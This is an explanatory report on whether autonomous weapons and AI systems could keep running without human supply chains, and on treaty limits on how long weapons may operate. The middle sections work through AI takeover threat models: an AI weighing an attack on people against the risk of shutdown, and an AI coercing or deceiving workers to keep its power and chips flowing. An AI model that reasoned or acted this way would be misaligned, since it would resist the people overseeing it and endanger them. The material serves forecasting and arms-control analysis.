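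The robots were much less capable than this example implies. A person controlled them from a keyboard in every physical experiment. The course had slopes and a ledge in helpful places, and the repair worked only on a slope. In another test, one robot lifted bars from above to help them form a second tetrahedron. The team tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final one worked in 3 of 10 attempts. In 2,000 simulated runs with random movements, the bars often formed flat shapes but never a tetrahedron.

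The robot also replaced the dead bar rather than repairing it. Each bar costs more than 200 dollars and contains factory-made motors, electronics and a battery. Weapons need many different parts, and a bar cannot replace an engine, a gun barrel or a camera. The magnetic joints sometimes came apart when a robot fell 30 centimetres, so they would probably not withstand a machine gun's recoil.

Wyder and colleagues call the applications of their work "distant but inevitable". The experiments support "distant" much better than "inevitable". The military has an interest in the research, since DARPA helped to fund it along with the civilian National Science Foundation, according to The Debrief's *Robot Metabolism*. Self-maintenance is an explicit aim. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots Grow Consuming Other Robots*, Wyder said that truly autonomous robots must sustain themselves physically as well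 as think for themselves.

### Nine people and a drone every three minutes

A force that cannot repair its machines can replace them if it can get new ones quickly enough, which is very difficult with large aircraft. The United States had lost at least 45 Reapers by August 2026, about a quarter of its fleet, according to a Washington Post report cited in Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026). Accidents, weather and lost communications reportedly account for only three or four losses a year (Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum*). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* reports that the manufacturer could offer fewer than 10 replacements and would have to build about five of those from parts in stock. The Air Force now wants a successor inexpensive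 enough that it can accept losing some.

Small drones are far easier to replace, but people still put them together. Volynskyi (2026), in *A drone made every three minutes*, describes an assembly line at the Ukrainian company Vyrii Industries. Nine people each do one step, starting with the frame, followed by the motors and then the wiring. An inspector then checks every drone and sends faulty ones back to whoever made the mistake.

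The line uses 27 minutes of labour per drone (nine people for three minutes each). Previously, one worker built four to six drones a day, or one every 80 to 120 minutes over an eight-hour day. Vyrii therefore cut labour per drone by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters just by dividing the work differently.

Other Ukrainian producers also work by hand. Inkstick's *From Florist to Drone Maker* shows volunteers learning to solder in an underground workshop, and Fox News' *A new kind of war* describes technicians assembling attack drones at tables in May 2026. Scroll.media's *Our Drones Are Modern And Adaptive* reports that in December 2025 a German and a Ukrainian company announced what they called Europe's first fully automated drone production line for Ukraine. But when the broadcaster RFE/RL visited the joint venture, its reporters found workers welding and assembling parts at metal tables.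 Machines may do other steps, but the line is not fully automated in any ordinary sense.

Hand assembly has advantages in this war. Vyrii can switch quickly between models, and OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, points out that scattered home workshops are harder for Russia to destroy than one big factory. The lack of robots therefore reflects what suits Ukraine now, and is weak evidence that robots could not do the work. Car factories automated much of their welding and painting decades ago, but still rely heavily on people for wiring because loose cables are awkward for robots to handle.

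Even partial automation can weaken people's control over production. Vyrii's line could make 160 drones in an eight-hour shift with nine workers, a job that would previously have taken 27 to 40 assemblers. The nine could still stop the line by walking out together, but a ruler who wanted to keep it going would need to find only nine loyal people, plus an inspector and the parts suppliers.

### The jobs without a robot

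No military system known to be in service does any of these jobs without people:

- opening up a damaged machine, finding the broken part and fitting a new one
- refilling an empty magazine from a depot, or clearing a jammed gun
- finding a vehicle that is stuck or wrecked, freeing it and bringing it home
- taking usable parts from wrecks and testing them before fitting them to other machines
- building a complete replacement from a stock of parts.

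Fitting new parts and refilling magazines look the easiest to automate, because an army could design its machines to suit a simple robot. If a drone's battery, motors and munitions each came in a sealed cassette with a standard connector, a robotic arm at a depot could swap whole cassettes without diagnosing the fault inside, much as docks now swap batteries. Freeing a robot from a collapsed trench would be much harder, because each wreck is different. But a force with plenty of cassettes could abandon its wrecks and keep going without mechanics until the cassettes ran out.

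## Could AI systems keep the industry behind them running without people?

No AI system in 2026 could keep the industry that supplies it running without people, and forecasters disagree by decades about when one could. An armed force with automated depots would still stop some time after its spare parts ran out, unless machines also ran the factories, mines and power plants that supply it. But an AI system might not have to replace all the workers there if enough of them kept working for it.

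In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published her definition of self-sufficient AI. Her definition requires the systems to keep copying themselves without people, so they would have to grow as well as survive.

Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar test in 2025. According to Coinlive, he would call an AI system generally intelligent if it could keep civilisation going by itself, in a robot body, after all humans had disappeared. Buterin assumes the system has a robot body, whereas Cotra counts only robots that already exist and do the work. An AI system could therefore pass his test but fail hers if people still maintained the power plants.

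### From the quartz mine to the data centre

The table shows roughly what would happen at each link in the chain if everyone stopped work today.

| Link | What people do there | If they all stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Supply fuel, handle faults, replace parts | Many plants stop within days or weeks |
| Grid | Balance supply and demand, repair lines | Faults black out one area after another |
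| Data centres | Replace failed servers, maintain the cooling | Backup diesel lasts a day or two after the grid fails |
| Chip factories | Adjust and repair the machines | Production stops almost at once, but existing AI processors last 5 to 7 years |
| Mines and refineries | Run and repair heavy machinery | Stocks last weeks or months |
| Transport | Drive, load and unload | Most deliveries stop the same day |
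| Robots | Assemble and repair them | Robots wear out and nothing replaces them |

The lifetime of the processors comes from the research group AI Impacts, and the other times are rough estimates.

To grow, the AI systems would need every part of the supply chain. In Cotra's list, robots mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power sources for the chips. Later the systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from solar storms.

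Robots have begun to do small parts of this work. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes humanoid robots that check electrical cabinets for China's State Grid, and wall-climbing robots that grind and inspect a large storage tank in four days, a job that takes workers at least 15 days. Most of this work is inspection, and a person still repairs any fault a robot finds in a cabinet.

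An armed AI system could be dangerous long before it met Cotra's definition, because it would not have to keep copying itself indefinitely. If its processors each lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half of them would still work after three years without any new chips. To run for that long, the system would need machines that could maintain its power and cooling, but it would not need chip factories or quartz mines.

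### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she had written in January that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

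Lee bases his forecast largely on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. They needed no great breakthrough, and the company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. Cotra expects faster progress because companies are automating physical work and software at the same time, and because she expects AI systems to become much more intelligent in general.

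They also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' software. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots far more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes many touch sensors and very precise control of force.

Robots most need good hands to replace people in manual work, but evidence from 2026 suggests that robot hands still lack sensitivity and are hard to manufacture. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human ones in dexterity but not in sensitivity. A person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, which no robot hand can match. Tesla has also had trouble manufacturing hands for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă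 neașteptată* reports that the hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, that some of the touch sensors have failed, and that workers still do much of the assembly by hand.

The software that controls robots is improving fast from a low level. *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*, by Леви, describes humanoids that fit nuts on a production line of the Chinese company Xiaomi. Their success rate in unusual situations rose from nearly 37 percent to just over 63 percent during the trials, but they still failed more than a third of the time. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that when humanoids face tasks they have not trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly".

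Lee himself suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign other machines to suit clumsy robot hands, for example by fitting bigger knobs. His objection then depends mainly on robots being unreliable.

### A robot that breaks after a few weeks

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a similar point in October 2026, when he told investors that it would make no sense to sell a robot that broke down after a few weeks (Playtech, *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as Musk's reasons for delaying Optimus deliveries.

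Durability matters even more if robots have to build their own replacements. Let *H* be the hours a robot works before it wears out beyond repair, and *h* the hours of robot labour it takes to make one robot, including all its parts and materials. Let *f* be the share of robots' working time left over after they have run the power plants, data centres and everything else. Then

$$\text{replacements made per robot} = \frac{f \times H}{h}$$

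and the robot population shrinks if the result is below 1. As an invented example, let *h* be 1,000 hours and *f* a quarter. A robot that works 20 hours a day and lasts three weeks gives 420 hours of labour, so it makes only about a tenth of a replacement. To break even it would have to last 4,000 hours, or 200 days.

Companies publish little about how long their humanoid robots last. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and says that the forearm failed most often. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* says these hours were spread over eleven months, which works out to less than four hours a day. The robot only loaded sheet-metal parts, and the people around it handled anything unusual.

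Humanoid robots at another factory have probably worked less than the reported figures suggest. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, handled over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours of work over a year, with a success rate above 98 percent. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At the robots' speed, 60,000 parts take only 580 to 670 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group, or less than 100 hours per robot.

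A robot that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. At a robotics conference in Boston in May, Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics pointed out that even a one-in-a-million error happens daily in a warehouse that ships a million items a day, according to the South Korean newspaper Money Today (2026). Lee says progress on the last few percent is also the hardest to predict. Ten years ago the self-driving car company Waymo could handle 99 percent of cases, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

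### Counting the robots

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The firm expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a lower count of about 19,100 for the same six months, while the industry report in Global Times claims over 40,000 for China alone.

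Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. That makes about 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reported in December that even there, most projects were still proofs of concept. The firm that WAM cites puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, but "commercial" may include reception desks and theme parks.

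Cotra asked Lee whether they should extrapolate from the growth in robot production if it doubled every year and everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing becomes predictable once it has taken off, but he did not accept that repairs become predictable too. He thinks the world would need 100 million to a billion robots. If production started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2036, which is close to Cotra's date.

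That total assumes that robots never wear out. If each lasted only a month, keeping 100 million at work would take 1.2 billion new robots a year, about the number of smartphones now sold worldwide each year. If production kept doubling, it would reach that level in 2041, only about five years later than the date without wear, but it is much harder to believe that production could keep doubling for that long.

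Forecasters expect slower growth. The firm that WAM cites predicts about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030, and IDC (2026) also expects a little over half a million. Growth at that rate, about 70 percent a year, would delay reaching 100 million until 2039.

TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026) puts Tesla's output in September at several hundred Optimus robots a week. Musk wants 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year, twenty times Counterpoint's forecast for the whole world in 2026. A manager at the parts maker Schaeffler told Money Today that current methods could not produce even hundreds of thousands, and that makers would first have to agree on standard gears and motors.

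Falling robot prices give Cotra more support. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan (roughly 23,000 dollars), according to Hindustan Times. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, told the newspaper that a robot able to assemble others like itself was less than two years away. Even if he is right, assembling a robot from delivered parts is only the last step in making one.

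Lee doubts that companies will want humanoid robots for most jobs. A simpler machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of a task more cheaply, with a person bringing it the parts. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and still employ people everywhere. A mine in Chile, for instance, would need someone on site for the last 1 percent.

### What the engineers never wrote down

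Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and rarely write it down. AI Impacts notes that other organisations have struggled to copy this expertise.

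Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems to do these jobs before anyone disappears, because automating them is profitable. Cotra adds that the systems may become good enough learners to work out the remaining jobs from textbooks and experiments, improving after a poor start.

Lee wasn't sure the profit would be so large, since replacing the workers might not make a factory run much faster. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and that automation would make it easier to build more factories. Lee agreed that people would try.

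His thought experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because it removes all the experts at once. With gradual automation, engineers would work beside the machines for years and correct the machines' mistakes. But the machines would learn least about rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten years may never come up while the engineers are there, yet with thousands of machines in the chain, some rare fault would occur almost every week. An AI system that had lost its human suppliers could ease the problem by making older, simpler chips, which would be slower and use more electricity but need less exacting equipment.

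Cotra thinks that, instead of relying on robots, very intelligent AI systems in a data centre might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her January post she imagined machines like bacteria that double in number within hours and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen, without needing quartz mines or robot hands.

Lee doesn't rule this out, but he compares it to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Similarly, engineers may have no substitute for a finger that heals after a cut, and finding one could take decades. This is the hardest part of the debate to judge, because it depends on what a system far more intelligent than people could invent, which production figures for humanoid robots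 don't measure.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

If AI systems still need people, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. AI Impacts puts it bluntly: "Murdering all humans is suicide" for such a system. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system needs electricity, spare parts and new processors.
2. People supply them.
3. If it kills those people before it can do their work, it will eventually stop running.
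4. A system with long-term goals must keep running to pursue them.
5. It therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone yet.

AI Impacts considers several objections. One is that the system might learn to do the work afterwards, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. Another is that it could practise beforehand, but an AI system making chips or running its own power grid would be easier to spot than one hiding its aims. This second answer is weaker now that companies want AI to do that work, because the practice would look like ordinary business and people would pay for it.

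The argument also assumes that the system has long-term goals. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and replies that a system without them would also have less reason to kill everyone. That is true of a planning system that seeks resources, but not of Turchin's three-instruction program, which would kill until its drones ran out of power. A system can also pursue a goal without trying to survive. Several of OpenAI's agents, for example, ended their own runs during the break-in at Hugging Face.

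The system must also judge its own abilities correctly. If it wrongly believed that it could run the power grid without people, it would have no reason to avoid killing them, and they would already be dead when the grid failed.

Even a system that understood its dependence perfectly might attack if it expected people to shut it down. Suppose it thinks people will do so with probability *q*, and that it would survive without them with probability *s*. If survival is all that matters to it, attacking looks better whenever

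$$s > 1 - q$$

An AI system facing a 10 percent risk of shutdown would need more than a 90 percent chance of surviving alone for acting against people to improve its odds of survival. If it were 95 percent sure that people were about to shut it down, a 6 percent chance would be enough. The deterrent is therefore weakest in a crisis, when people have noticed something wrong and are trying to shut the system down.

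Finally, the argument covers only extinction. An AI system could destroy a city of a million people and still have power plants, mines and chip factories elsewhere, unless the city contained something irreplaceable. It could also take control without killing many people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical work.

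### Workers with earpieces

An AI system that depends on people can survive as long as they keep working, whether for pay, under threat or because someone has deceived them. In the debate, Cotra described a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces do whatever the AI tells them. They would do physical work alongside millions of robots, using the AI's expertise.

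Lee agreed that something like this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, because the remaining jobs are so varied and scattered, from mining and logging to climbing telephone poles. He also hoped that people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but nobody has worked out the figure properly.

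The number of people the industry still needs matters because a small workforce is much easier to control. Paying ten million people 50,000 dollars a year costs 500 billion dollars, but an AI system could pay a thousand people a million dollars each for one billion. It could also guard a thousand people with a modest number of armed machines. Cotra argues that once the industry needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious part of the threat.

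Many warehouse workers already take detailed instructions from software, through headsets that direct them to the next shelf. Hindustan Times describes a San Francisco start-up called Asimov that pays people to wear sensors while they do their normal jobs, so that robots can learn from the recordings. The equipment in Cotra's example is ordinary, although none of these people is working for a rogue AI.

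Robots can also depend on hidden human labour. Some companies have workers in low-wage countries who watch over small fleets of delivery robots, according to Hindustan Times, and TechTarget notes that people have secretly helped some robots presented as autonomous. These people could stop the robots by logging off, but if an AI system hired them through an ordinary company, they might never learn that they had a reason to.

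Most people in the supply chain would not need persuading to keep AI systems running, although AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder to win over all of them than a small, selected group, since they live all over the world and hold different beliefs. The staff of a power station keep it running for hospitals and homes, and any data centre on the same grid gets electricity too, so they might have to black out their own town to cut off the AI.

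Forced labour has supported armies before. Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in its factories and mines, and many of them worked slowly or sabotaged what they made. The regime also depended on the loyalty of its human guards. An AI system with its own weapons could do without human guards, but it would still have trouble forcing skilled engineers to do careful work that it could not check.

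An AI with weapons can therefore keep running without being able to supply itself, if the weapons stop people from withholding what its machines need. This is less secure for the AI than full independence, because workers willing to risk their lives can still shut off the power. But it is far closer to what current technology allows, and it would not require robot miners or robot chip engineers.

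### When people only get in the way

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes what might follow the first self-sufficient AI. She divides the automation of any sector into stages by how its output would change if the people, or the AI systems, suddenly disappeared. The figures below are invented, with 100 as the normal output of people and AI together.

| Stage | AI without people | People without AI |
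|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 40 |
| Adequacy: AI can just about manage alone | 5 | 30 |
| Parity: losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | 25 | 20 |
| Supremacy: output rises without people | 105 | 2 |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can no longer help the best programs. It has not reached even adequacy in farming, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people to work with them.

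Cotra expects AI research to become adequate within a couple of years, reach parity about two years later, and reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data. She thinks AI production, from power plants to chip factories, would then pass through the same stages, at a pace that depended mainly on how quickly companies installed the systems and built enough machines for them to operate. Lee's objections about breakdowns and repairs apply fully to this installation and construction, which software alone cannot finish.

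Cotra writes that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. She reasons that machines able to run the entire chain would also be better than people at any physical contest, including war. A takeover would still require the machines of rival countries to act together, or one side's machines to defeat the rest. A country could also keep people in its army even if this made the army weaker, but it would then have to trust its rivals to do the same.

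If no country needed people to run the industry behind its army, a government that wanted to stop its own army could not do so by withholding supplies. Even if its miners, mechanics and power station staff all walked out, the machines would keep working.

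## What rules and design choices keep such weapons dependent on people?

No arms treaty requires an armed machine to depend on people for its energy or repairs, but some rules limit how long a weapon may keep working after people lose control of it. The oldest of these rules cover mines, which stay armed for years without upkeep. Governments have tried since 1907 to make mines stop working on their own. In talks on autonomous weapons, governments have taken up the idea of limiting how long a weapon may operate, but without the mine rules' numerical limits.

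### One hour adrift

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them. Many broke loose and kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the war ended. China had been neutral, but its delegate told the 1907 Hague peace conference that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese people.

The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, whose first article has three rules:

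- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

A crew may keep a floating mine armed for as long as they control it, but it must become harmless within an hour of leaving their control. In a one-knot current, it would drift less than two kilometres in that hour. If it stayed armed for thirty days, it could drift more than 1,300 kilometres.

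The convention has large gaps. It covers only contact mines, not the later magnetic and acoustic ones, and Russia never signed it. An anchored mine can stay armed throughout a war, since the parties promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless after a limited time. Sailors also can't tell from a distance whether a drifting mine has disarmed itself, so when mines drifted towards the Bosphorus in March 2022, Turkish navy divers had to treat them as live.

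### Thirty days on land

The main modern rules on land mines are in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons causing excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its Amended Protocol II, from 1996, requires two mechanisms in each anti-personnel mine that is scattered by aircraft or artillery, or laid by hand outside a fenced, marked and guarded area. One blows the mine up. The other, called self-deactivation, disables it by irreversibly using up a part it needs, such as a battery.

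No more than 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine. If an army scatters 10,000, up to 1,000 may be left after a month and 10 after four months. The battery therefore has to disable at least 99 of every 100 mines that failed to blow up:

$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

These standards cover design and manufacture, and mines may perform worse after a winter in mud. Even at the permitted failure rate, a thousand out of a million mines would remain live.

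Both treaties limit how long a weapon can stay active without human control, but the Hague treaty's one-hour limit starts when control ends, and the other treaty's thirty-day limit starts when the mine reaches the ground. The Hague method makes more sense for a machine that stays in radio contact for months, because the machine can keep working while somebody is in charge of it. For a drone with no radio, the two methods are nearly the same, since control ends at launch.

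The protocol also relies on a mine's battery running out as a safety measure. A solar cell that recharged the battery would defeat this second mechanism, and the law would then depend entirely on the first.

Many governments decided that timers were not enough. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves, because a child can set off an active mine as easily as a soldier can. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that several European countries have recently left the treaty over Russian threats. A time limit addresses the fear of a weapon that nobody can stop, but not the legal and moral objections to what the weapon does before the limit is reached.

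### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Diplomats and specialists have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. Their 2023 report, the subject of Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), already recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. A more detailed draft followed, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Under that draft, states should:

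- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement
- make sure that people can deactivate it in good time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

The draft sets no numerical limits like the hour, the thirty days or the one in a thousand. When some states wanted to weaken its measures further, the Red Cross (ICRC) delegate objected that they were already general, with no precise maximum for area or time, and that treating them as optional would make them meaningless (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

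The measure's "and/or" wording also means that a weapon with a working off switch needs no timer. A solar-powered armed robot could therefore run for years and still comply, as long as people were able to deactivate it. If the off switch failed, nothing else in the measure would stop the robot.

The ICRC wanted the draft to go further. Besides a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can stop being military targets, and the paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The ICRC made this argument about civilian safety, but it applies especially to weapons that wait, because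 a bus's use may change within hours, while a tank will still be a military object months later.

The experts adopted their final, non-binding text by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

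Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and may judge the text harshly, but two of these deletions matter a great deal for endurance. A timer is a matter of design because engineers have to build it into a weapon before anyone uses it, and mine law's one-in-a-thousand standard is a reliability requirement. If the text covers neither design nor reliability, a weapon whose timer fails half the time could satisfy a rule on self-deactivation.

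The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had earlier removed a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" could weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block the text.

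The definition of an autonomous weapon remained fairly broad. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch said on the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for (a further United Nations transcript). A weapon that attacks a particular enemy formation soldiers have picked out can fall outside the definition. But the definition covers any weapon that is given only a category of target and determines which objects belong to it, so it would include a drone that looks for propane tanks, as one reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia.

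### How long is a decision good for?

Delegates disagreed most about whether people must stay in control the whole time a weapon operates. Singapore's delegate called constant control impossible in practice, because air defence threats arrive within seconds. Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgement through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising every stage. Türkiye put on record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control, and that weapons could still act on their own within an authorised mission, "including for self-protection and navigation".

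The ICRC partly agreed, saying that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

These positions are reasonable for a gun that defends a ship for twenty minutes, but they become much weaker as the operation gets longer. Suppose an officer checks a valley on Monday morning, finds only enemy vehicles and activates a weapon for six hours. Her judgement probably still holds at noon. If she activates it for six months, refugees may settle in the valley and the war may end while the weapon is still active. A rule that requires only human judgement at activation would treat both cases alike. The duration limit in the December draft was supposed to address this difference, but without a maximum it leaves each army to decide whether six months is short enough.

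### Two more years of talks

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. It ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The group of experts will do this and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

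Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), so the conference chose a vaguer verb. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of the three could have blocked an agreement.

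At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The United States also prefers national guidelines (The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). A state can therefore object to a treaty and still accept rules, as long as each government writes its own. China took a middle position and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

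The outcome was weaker than most countries wanted but stronger than the one five years earlier. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), the previous review conference agreed only to ten days of further talks. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and counted 40 countries that wanted new law. In August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 130 such countries, and in October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The best measure of firm support is probably the 70 CCW parties that had said by September that they would negotiate on the experts' text, since voting for a resolution commits a government to very little.

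Those 70 could go ahead without a consensus. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties (65 of 128) can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Governments could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Either way, the rules would bind only the countries that joined. The largest producers would presumably stay out, although the land-mine treaty has put some pressure on countries that never joined.

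### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed national policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version, which predates the update ordered in June 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

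The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. The 2012 version addressed lost contact more directly. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves if communications were lost.

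Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt if an operator supervises them and they don't target people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

The directive limits a weapon's operation to the period its commander intends, so a weapon activated for six hours may not continue into a seventh. This is better than no limit, but the directive sets no maximum period, so a commander could choose six months. It also sets no limit on how often a weapon may fail, and a later administration can rewrite it without the approval of Congress or any other country.

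### A supplier that said no

Anthropic tried to add a limit of its own by selling its Claude models to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement of 26 February 2026. He said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight did not exist, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that it had not accepted.

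Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

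Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic said it wanted weapons without human involvement in 2026, so they mainly disagreed about who should have the power to refuse. The Pentagon has a serious case, because Anthropic, unlike the government, is unelected, and an army can't plan a campaign around software whose maker may object halfway through. But "any lawful use" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because American law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons and the directive allows them after review.

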